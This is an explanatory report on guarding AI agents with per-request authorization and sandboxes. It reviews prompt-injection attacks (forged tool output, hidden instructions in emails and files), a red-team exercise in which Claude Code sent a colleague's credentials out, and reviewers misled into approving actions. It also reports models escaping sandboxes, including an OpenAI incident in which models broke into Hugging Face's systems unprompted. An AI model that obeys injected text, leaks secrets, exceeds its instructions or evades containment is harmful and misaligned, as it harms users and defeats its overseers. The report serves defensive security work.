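People can write the rules before the agent starts work. A colleague can then review them, and the same call always gets the same answer. But people can't foresee every case, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes hand-written rules for agents as error-prone, even with tools that check their format and look for overlapping conditions. Rules that cover a whole year's work also tend to be broad. A rule that lets the agent export the accounts for the auditors every January may also let it export them in June, when the user has asked only for a summary.

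Other designs derive narrower rules from the current task. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) turns the user's request into a short-lived certificate that can narrow the agent's standing permissions but never widen them. When Ana asks for a summary of this month's bills, the certificate covers reading and summarizing those bills. The export tool disappears from the model's tool list, and a direct call to it fails. Only Ana's own message can authorize actions, so an attachment can't add any to the certificate. If she asks the agent to record an expense of 23.50 dollars and it tries to record 2,350, the call exceeds what the certificate allows.

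Some requests need more than one certificate. If Ana writes "find the duplicate bills, show them to me and delete the one I choose", the agent first gets permission only to read. After she picks a bill, it gets permission to delete only that bill.

This works less well when the request is vague. "Pay whatever is due this week" names no bills or amounts, so the details have to come from material that an attacker may have written. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model write the initial rules from the user's task and propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that can prove logical statements, then checks whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones didn't. Progent applies narrower rules automatically, but wider ones need approval.

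In one example, a user tells an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial rules only let the agent search for that email. One of Alice's tasks is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the agent needs permission to read emails and post messages. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Sending email would require another expansion of the agent's permissions, which the user can refuse. But the solver can't distinguish the legitimate expansion from the malicious one, since both requests came from emails. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* recommends that a separate model review such changes, because Progent's updates rely too much on the wording of a prompt.

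A model can also assess each action while the agent runs. It might flag three payments for one delivery as odd, even if nobody has written a rule about instalments. But an attacker can write text that misleads both the agent and the model assessing its actions, and that model may give different answers to the same question.

Some indirect evidence is discouraging. Shi and colleagues tested three prompt injection detectors, and all three missed many attacks and raised many false alarms. A safety classifier in *aiAuthZ* flagged only four of eight attacks, because the others read like ordinary requests. But these programs look for malicious text and don't compare a tool call with what Ana asked for, so a current model given that job might do better.

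In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) had two models review records of simulated bank transfers after the fact to find forbidden ones. Grok 4.6 found 99.1% of the confirmed cases, while Mistral Medium 3.5 found 64.4%. A company would need to test a particular model before relying on it for this kind of review.

A company can combine all three sources. Rules written by people can set the outer limits, the task can narrow them, and a model can be allowed to refuse or escalate a call but not to permit one that the rules forbid. Progent already combines the first two this way. It applies its fixed rules first, and the rules derived from the task can't override them.

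### How many attacks the checks stopped

The tests below use different attacks and measure different kinds of harm, so their results can't be used to rank the systems. AgentDojo and ASB are public collections of agent tasks and attacks.

| Test | Who wrote the attacks | Without the check | With the check | Effect on useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | Other researchers | 39.9% of attacks succeeded | 1.0% succeeded | Little change |
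| Shi and colleagues, ASB | Other researchers | 70.3% succeeded | 3.9% succeeded | Little change |
| *aiAuthZ*, AgentDojo banking tasks | Other researchers | None succeeded | None succeeded | Tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% |
| Uchibeke, simulated bank | Contestants | Forbidden payments in 0.18% of trials | None | Not tested |
| Zhu and Wang, 176 scripted tasks | Zhu and Wang | No unsafe action completed | No unsafe action completed | Tasks completed or ready for review fell from 100% to 86% |

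Progent's results are the best evidence that a check can stop attacks without interfering with the agent's work. Shi and colleagues used benchmarks written by others, and in the main tests they automatically approved every expansion of the rules, as a careless user might. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. On ASB, most of the successful attacks used tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools.

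The agent in the main tests ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Newer models resist more attacks on their own, so a check has fewer to block. With Claude Sonnet 4, attack success on AgentDojo was 6.8% without Progent and 0.5% with it. In *aiAuthZ*, two 2026 models resisted every attack in the banking tests on their own. They still made seven tool calls that the attacker wanted, such as payments and password changes, and the gateway blocked them all.

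*aiAuthZ* also reports that its gateway cut attack success to 0% for 15 models across eight scenarios. The paper treats every attacker as a non-owner of the agent and reserves the dangerous tools for owners, so the gateway's rules were bound to block every attack. The models' own refusal rates are more informative. Among the models tested on all eight scenarios, the best refused every attack, the worst refused 38%, and the most expensive refused only half.

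The largest test of payments came from a public contest. Between March and August 2026, Uchibeke's company offered 6,500 dollars in prizes to people who could persuade a simulated bank's agent to make forbidden transfers. Uchibeke then replayed 4,371 of the contestants' attacks against 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with and without the authorization check. Three of the contest's five levels permitted some recipients and forbade others. On those levels, without the check, the models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 trials. With the check, they did so in none of 69,297 trials, although 25,370 of those trials included a successful payment to a permitted recipient.

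Contestants obtained 112 of the 140 forbidden payments by writing text that imitated the output of the bank's tool for verifying recipients and showed the recipient as already approved. Seven of the 14 models sent money in response. This never worked with the check in place, because the decision service compared the actual recipient with the approved list and did not use the conversation.

The test had no failures, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/790, or 0.38%, at 95% confidence. Uchibeke calculates the uncertainty from the 790 contest sessions, treated as independent, instead of the 69,297 trials, because many trials replayed messages from the same contestant.

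An earlier comparison from the contest is weaker evidence, though its result looks more dramatic. Uchibeke reports that 74.6% of attempts succeeded at the easiest level, where the agent could pay anyone, and that none of 879 succeeded at the hardest, where it had no permission to make payments.

Zhu and Wang also ran 306 trials with real models. The models completed no unsafe action, but in 9% to 27% of attack cases the system accepted an unsafe draft for a person to review. At Ana's company, such a draft might be a payment to the wrong account that needs only her click to go through. After studying the failures, Zhu and Wang tightened the certificates. In a reanalysis of the same trials, the tighter certificates eliminated the unsafe drafts but also substantially reduced the useful work completed.

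Authorizing each action adds little delay compared with the model's own response time, which ranged from 1.1 to 12.5 seconds in *aiAuthZ*. Uchibeke's cloud service had a median decision time of 53 ms, not counting the network trip. *aiAuthZ* reports decision times of at most 0.03 ms, which is surprisingly low for a decision that supposedly includes two encrypted database writes.

### Permitted calls that do harm

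A series of permitted payments can add up to a theft. The sample passport in *Before the Tool Call* allows 5,000 dollars per payment and 25,000 a day. If a dishonest supplier on the company's approved list hid instructions in its bills, the agent could pay it 5,000 dollars five times a day, or 125,000 dollars in a working week, without exceeding either limit. Uchibeke acknowledges the weakness and says a draft of the next version keeps running totals over longer periods.

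The calls may also involve different tools. Ana's agent is allowed to read the personnel files to answer a question about travel expenses, and it is allowed to email suppliers. If it reads the files and then emails the paper supplier, it can reveal salaries. To prevent this, the decision service needs a record of what the agent has already read. *aiAuthZ* describes a system called CaMeL that turns the user's request into a fixed program, so that text the agent reads later can't change the steps. CaMeL also attaches permissions that control which tool calls may go ahead.

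A rule that limits who can receive a message doesn't control what the message contains. The agent has a good reason to email the paper supplier about a missing delivery, but a hidden instruction could make it include a rival supplier's prices. The rule would still allow the email because the address is on the approved list.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem on supercomputers. An agent there needs an encrypted connection to the company that runs its model, and this connection is always permitted. A hijacked agent can therefore put secret data into an ordinary message to its model. The paper's system, AEGIS, monitors which files, programs and network addresses the agent uses and compares them once a second with what its job requires. If the agent breaks a rule, AEGIS can slow the job, cut off its access to shared files, pause it or end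 it.

AEGIS caught all four types of attack in three trials each, after about half a second. By then, 50 to 519 bytes had typically left the machine, enough for a password. Checking ten times a second cut the delay to about 50 ms but raised the monitoring system's processor use from 0.04% to 0.44%. In a separate test, AEGIS caught one of the four attacks only by matching known phrases, which an attacker could reword. Li and colleagues wrote the attacks themselves. They saw no false alarms but tested only 42 harmless actions.

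A permitted call can also give the agent new powers. Suppose a company lets its agent spend 20 dollars on a rented computer for reading scanned bills. The price is within the limit and the provider is approved, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential for the company's whole cloud account. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose quarantining anything the agent acquires until other software has checked what it can do. A separate decision then determines whether the agent may use it. A spending limit can't replace this check, because a free account may carry dangerous permissions and a refunded purchase may leave a working credential.

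Zhu and Wang's rules accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones when tested on prepared records of events. In another test with real software containers, the two harmless cases ran and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a container without authorization. Zhu and Wang built both the rules and the tests, so the results mainly show that the software follows the design.

A rule may also be too coarse to separate proper payments from improper ones. At one level of Uchibeke's contest, the bank had a single approved recipient, and the models requested a payment in 79% of trials without the check. Nearly all of those requests named the approved recipient. Uchibeke didn't count them as failures, but didn't determine whether any of the payments had a legitimate reason. Similarly, the rule "pay known suppliers up to 5,000 dollars" would let Ana's agent pay for paper that never arrived.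 The company could instead require a matching order and delivery record, if it keeps those records somewhere the agent can't edit them.

### Needed actions that the rules refuse

Stricter rules also block more legitimate work. In the banking tests, the list of approved payees in *aiAuthZ* blocked a legitimate payment to someone new. That refusal alone reduced completed tasks from 100% to 80%. Ana's company would have the same problem with every new supplier, unless it escalated first payments to her instead of refusing them.

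Progent makes a similar trade-off when the agent needs wider permissions. Refusing every expansion gave the best security of its automatic settings, while accepting every expansion let the agent finish more tasks. Having a person decide on each expansion was more secure than accepting them all and let the agent finish more tasks than refusing them all. Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo required approval. That share would probably be higher for an agent that often gets new instructions by email, and the frequent requests could lead to approval fatigue.

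At the contest level that allowed no payments, the check refused 9,385 calls in 4,960 trials, so the models often tried again. These retries did no harm because the check refused every one, but an agent with a command line might have looked for a way around the check.

### From tests to working companies

These tests show that software outside the model can enforce a rule even after an attacker has deceived the model. They provide much less evidence about how often a company's rules will be right, because the researchers usually knew which actions they wanted to block.

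Most of the attackers also couldn't react to the defence. The replayed contest messages stayed the same whether or not the check refused a payment. A thief who learns that payments to unknown accounts fail would change his approach, for example by getting his account approved as a new supplier and then sending ordinary bills. Shi and colleagues did test Progent against an attack adapted to exploit users' mistakes, and report that the system still stopped much of it. The original contestants could adjust their messages as they went, but the strongest result from the live contest comes from the level where the agent couldn't pay anyone.

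None of these studies compares losses at a company before and after it introduced such checks. A company can collect some evidence itself by running the check in what Zhu and Wang call shadow mode, which records decisions without enforcing them. Google's simulator did much the same before Google moved laptops to the new network. After a month, Ana could count how many of the payments that the check would have refused were legitimate. To learn about attacks too, the company would have to send the agent forged bills and let its testers rewrite them after each refusal.

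## Sandboxes compared with per-request authorization for AI agents

A check on each tool call works only if the agent has to make that call. An agent with a command line can write a script that deletes files or contacts a website, and those actions may never go through the authorization gateway. A sandbox restricts the agent whether it uses a tool call or a script, by controlling which files the software inside can read or change, which other programs it can run or interfere with, and which network addresses it can reach.

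A sandbox is a perimeter, like a firewall, but it protects the outside world from the program inside rather than protecting a company's computers from the outside world. Both create an implicit trust zone because neither checks what happens within its boundary.

Suppose Ana's company lets its invoices agent write short scripts to extract amounts from scanned bills. The agent's sandbox lets it read a folder of bills, change files in a separate work folder, and connect to two addresses. One belongs to the company that runs the agent's model, and the other is the gateway in front of payments.

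### How sandboxes confine an agent

The lightest sandboxes use restrictions built into the operating system. A program opens files and network connections through the kernel, which can block them. The same restrictions apply to any script or program that the agent starts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this arrangement for Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on the programmer's computer.

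A container gives the agent its own files and processes but normally shares the machine's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel may let the agent escape the container. In Anthropic's chat service, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's machines. The container uses gVisor, software that puts an extra layer between the program and the kernel. The container's files last for only one session.

A small virtual machine has its own kernel. If the agent takes over that kernel, it still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that separates the virtual machine from the real computer. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs its code this way and can reach only the folders the user has chosen. The user can make a folder read-only, or let the agent change files there but not delete them. The developers of the coding tool Cursor rejected virtual machines for Apple computers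 because they take longer to start and use more memory (Haugland, 2026, *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*).

Any of these sandboxes can also use a network proxy. The sandbox blocks every connection except the one to the proxy, which checks each requested address against a list of allowed addresses. The proxy connects Ana's agent to the payments gateway, but if the agent tries to reach an unfamiliar file-sharing site, the proxy refuses or sends the request to a person for approval.

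According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), a sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. An agent could send out any secret it can read if the network were open, and it could get around network limits by using unrestricted file access to escape the sandbox.

### Limits that don't depend on intent

A sandbox applies the same limits whether the agent is following Ana's instructions, an attacker's instructions or its own mistaken plan. This is useful when the harmful instruction comes from a legitimate user. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step told the agent to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 of those times.

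Software that compares an agent's actions with its user's request would have found no mismatch, because the user's own request called for those actions. A sandbox could have stopped the theft by hiding the credentials or blocking the address, without determining anyone's intent.

Administrators also don't have to predict every harmful action. If the sandbox lets the agent change only the work folder, the agent can't delete the company's accounts with a command, a script or a program it has just downloaded. Training a model to resist attacks doesn't set such a limit. Anthropic reports that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time in one prompt injection test, but the rate rose to 5 or 6% when attackers had 100 tries and could adapt.

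Sandboxes also reduce how often an agent stops to ask permission. Claude Code originally asked before running most commands or changing files. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that sandboxing had cut these requests by 84% in its internal usage. It didn't publish the number of users or sessions, the period measured or how it made the comparison. The figure may not apply to other companies, whose programmers may need different files and websites.

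Cursor's developers report a smaller effect. Haugland writes that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, but doesn't explain how Cursor measured this. Both figures measure interruptions, not accidents or attacks. They are evidence of greater safety only if people review the remaining requests more carefully, or had been reviewing the earlier ones badly.

### Approval fatigue

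NIST warned that people who get too many permission requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measured this approval fatigue. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a command or take another single action, but they reject 39% of the whole plans Claude shows them.

Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

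The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than Ana would be with her company's money. Part of the fall from 17% to 5% may also reflect haste rather than fatigue, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner and Anthropic doesn't report choosing the moment of the test at random. Anthropic was also promoting its automatic reviewer, auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic announced in the post that auto mode would become the default. But even if careful users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss more than half.

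Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. If a sandbox spares Ana 50 routine requests, she has less reason to turn off the rest.

### Every allowed connection is a way out

Ana's agent needs to reach payments to pay anyone, and it may also need her mailbox, the bank's website and a shared drive. Each connection makes the agent more useful but gives an attacker another way to do harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and any access to the network weakens the isolation.

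A basic proxy checks where a request is going but not what it is for. An outside researcher showed Anthropic how an attacker could exploit this in Claude Cowork. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy let the upload through because it had to allow connections to Anthropic's own service.

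Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the current session's token, so a request with the attacker's key now fails. In effect, Anthropic added per-request authorization to a connection the sandbox had allowed. It also concluded that adding an address to the sandbox's list of allowed addresses gives the agent access to every function available there.

Some sandboxes are weaker than they look. According to NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench*, an agent in a container can still read secrets stored in environment variables, the settings passed to programs when they start. Some sandboxes also fail to start and give no warning, which leaves the agent unconfined. Customers can't easily identify these weaknesses in advance, and the programmer Willison (2026) complains that sandbox makers rarely document their products thoroughly, although he praises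 Anthropic's documentation.

Strong isolation can also block a company's own security monitoring. The software that companies run on employees' computers to detect break-ins can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards but acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

### Requests that never reach a check

Per-request authorization cannot stop a script that deletes every file in the work folder, because the script sends no request to the policy decision point.

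Requests that reach the authorization check can still cause harm in combination, so the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises companies to monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions.

The two approaches fail differently in these five cases:

| What the agent does | Sandbox | Per-request authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes local files | Limits the loss to folders the agent may change | Can refuse a call to a "delete" tool, but doesn't cover a script that deletes the files directly |
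| Pays the wrong supplier | Doesn't help, because the agent needs to reach payments | Refuses the payment if the account isn't on file |
| Sends secrets to an allowed site | Helps only if the agent can't read the secrets | Helps if the rules cover the receiving account or the content as well as the site |
| Uses a credential it found by chance | Helps if the credential or the service it opens is out of reach | Helps if the request has to pass through the company's gateway, or if the service rejects the credential |
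| Attacks another company's system | Blocks the attack unless the agent escapes or gets there through an allowed address | Covers only traffic through the company's gateway, and each request may look harmless |

Whether a sandbox can prevent a harmful deletion depends partly on where the data is stored. Anthropic describes an agent that a user asked to "clean up old branches" (lines of work in a code project). The agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. A sandbox would have protected other files on the user's computer, but it would probably have allowed this deletion because programmers usually need a connection to that server. A per-request rule could have required approval for deleting anything on the server.

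*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance that CISA and its partners published in May, describes a wrongful payment. A company connects a purchasing agent to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. Confining the agent to those three systems wouldn't prevent this, because approving purchases is its job. Checking each payment against the contract might prevent it, provided the attacker couldn't also change the copy used for the check.

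Both approaches have difficulty with credentials that an agent finds by chance. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes outside the project folder but generally lets the agent read other files, so administrators have to hide the ones that contain credentials. If PocketOS's agent needed Railway's API for its ordinary work, a sandbox's list of allowed addresses would have included it. The sandbox could then have prevented the deletion only by stopping the agent from reading the token.

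Anthropic's web version of Claude Code combines a sandbox with a check on each request to a code repository. The agent gets a limited credential that works only with a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks what the agent is asking to do, including whether it is sending code to the right branch, and only then adds the real credential, which the agent never holds.

### When confinement failed in July 2026

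A sandbox can also fail to contain the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and, without being told to, those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

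Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Operators can't learn from such signs that a sandbox has failed if nobody investigates them.

OpenAI responded by building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and tightening control over its model files. It also gave much more computing power to software that monitors the models' written reasoning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* divides the plan into containment, monitoring, alignment (training models to act as intended) and incident response, so OpenAI no longer relies on containment alone.

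OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer of agent actions on records from the incident. The reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, according to a passage of the report that CyberScoop quotes. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI already knew which records contained an attack, and the passage doesn't give the number of dangerous actions the reviewer missed. According to the same passage, models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

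An agent that handles invoices is much less likely to attack its sandbox than a model whose task is to find security flaws. But Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox just to finish the work they had been given. It says that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to block.

### Products that use both

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines a sandbox with a check at its edge. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex normally has no network access and can change files only in the current project. A separate approval policy determines when it must ask for more. With the automatic reviewer turned on, OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes these steps:

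1. Codex works inside the sandbox without asking permission.
2. When it needs to do something outside, such as contact a website, it requests approval.
3. A second AI agent reviews the request and gives its decision and reasons.
4. If the reviewer approves, the action goes ahead. If not, Codex has to find a safer way or ask the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewer examined the other 720. It approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other three. Without the reviewer, Codex would have interrupted someone 720 times.

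The reviewer never examined the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, so Codex could have damaged the project there unchecked. Trębacz and colleagues also found requests that misled the reviewer into approving actions it should have refused. They say the reviewer can't guarantee security or reliably stop a model that hides what it is trying to do.

OpenAI (2026) describes further limits on its own employees' use of Codex. A network policy allows expected addresses, blocks some others and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar one. Other rules let Codex run common harmless commands outside the sandbox without approval, but block certain dangerous ones or send them for review. Administrators set requirements that employees can't override, and the security team uses Codex's logs to help work out why the agent took an unusual action.

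Claude Code's auto mode also uses a language model to review actions. In a March 2026 test on 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, the reviewer allowed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of these errors, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer, and in October 2026 announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for several of its plans. The company still advises users to review important changes to live systems themselves.

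Ana's company should still rely on fixed rules about amounts and accounts for a payment of 42,000 dollars. A language model is more useful for requests that no rule covers, such as an unusual command on the agent's own machine.

### Which should come first?

Government advice calls for both kinds of control. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a company that checks permissions only when an agent starts may keep relying on an outdated approval, and that poor separation between agents lets an attacker move from one to another. In their example, an attacker uses both weaknesses to get from a customer support agent to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The guidance recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks, which would rule out giving an agent control of payments. NIST's August post treats identity as the foundation and mentions sandboxes as an option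 for agents on a user's own computer.

Software developers often prioritize sandboxing. Anthropic recommends limiting the agent's environment before trying to influence the model's behaviour. Zed, which makes a code editor, argues that sandboxing is the best way to constrain agents until they can reliably tell what a user would want. Its editor now sandboxes the agent's command line and web-fetching tool by default.

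Security vendors disagree more on emphasis than on principle. At a conference on zero trust in December, Gary Barlet of Illumio urged US agencies to block an agent's network connections by default and allow only specific ones, MeriTalk reports. Nitin Pillai of Appgate put more weight on giving each agent its own identity and evaluating the risk of every request. Illumio sells software that divides networks into small segments, and Appgate sells identity-based access control, so each recommended an approach close to his company's product.

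Whether to build the sandbox or the per-request rules first should probably depend on what the agent can do. A coding agent with a command line can take far more actions than anyone could write rules for, so its developers have good reason to build the sandbox first. An invoices agent whose only tool pays approved bills has little to confine, and most of the danger is in the payments it is allowed to request. Ana's company should start with the rules for those payments, and add a sandbox before it gives the agent a command line.
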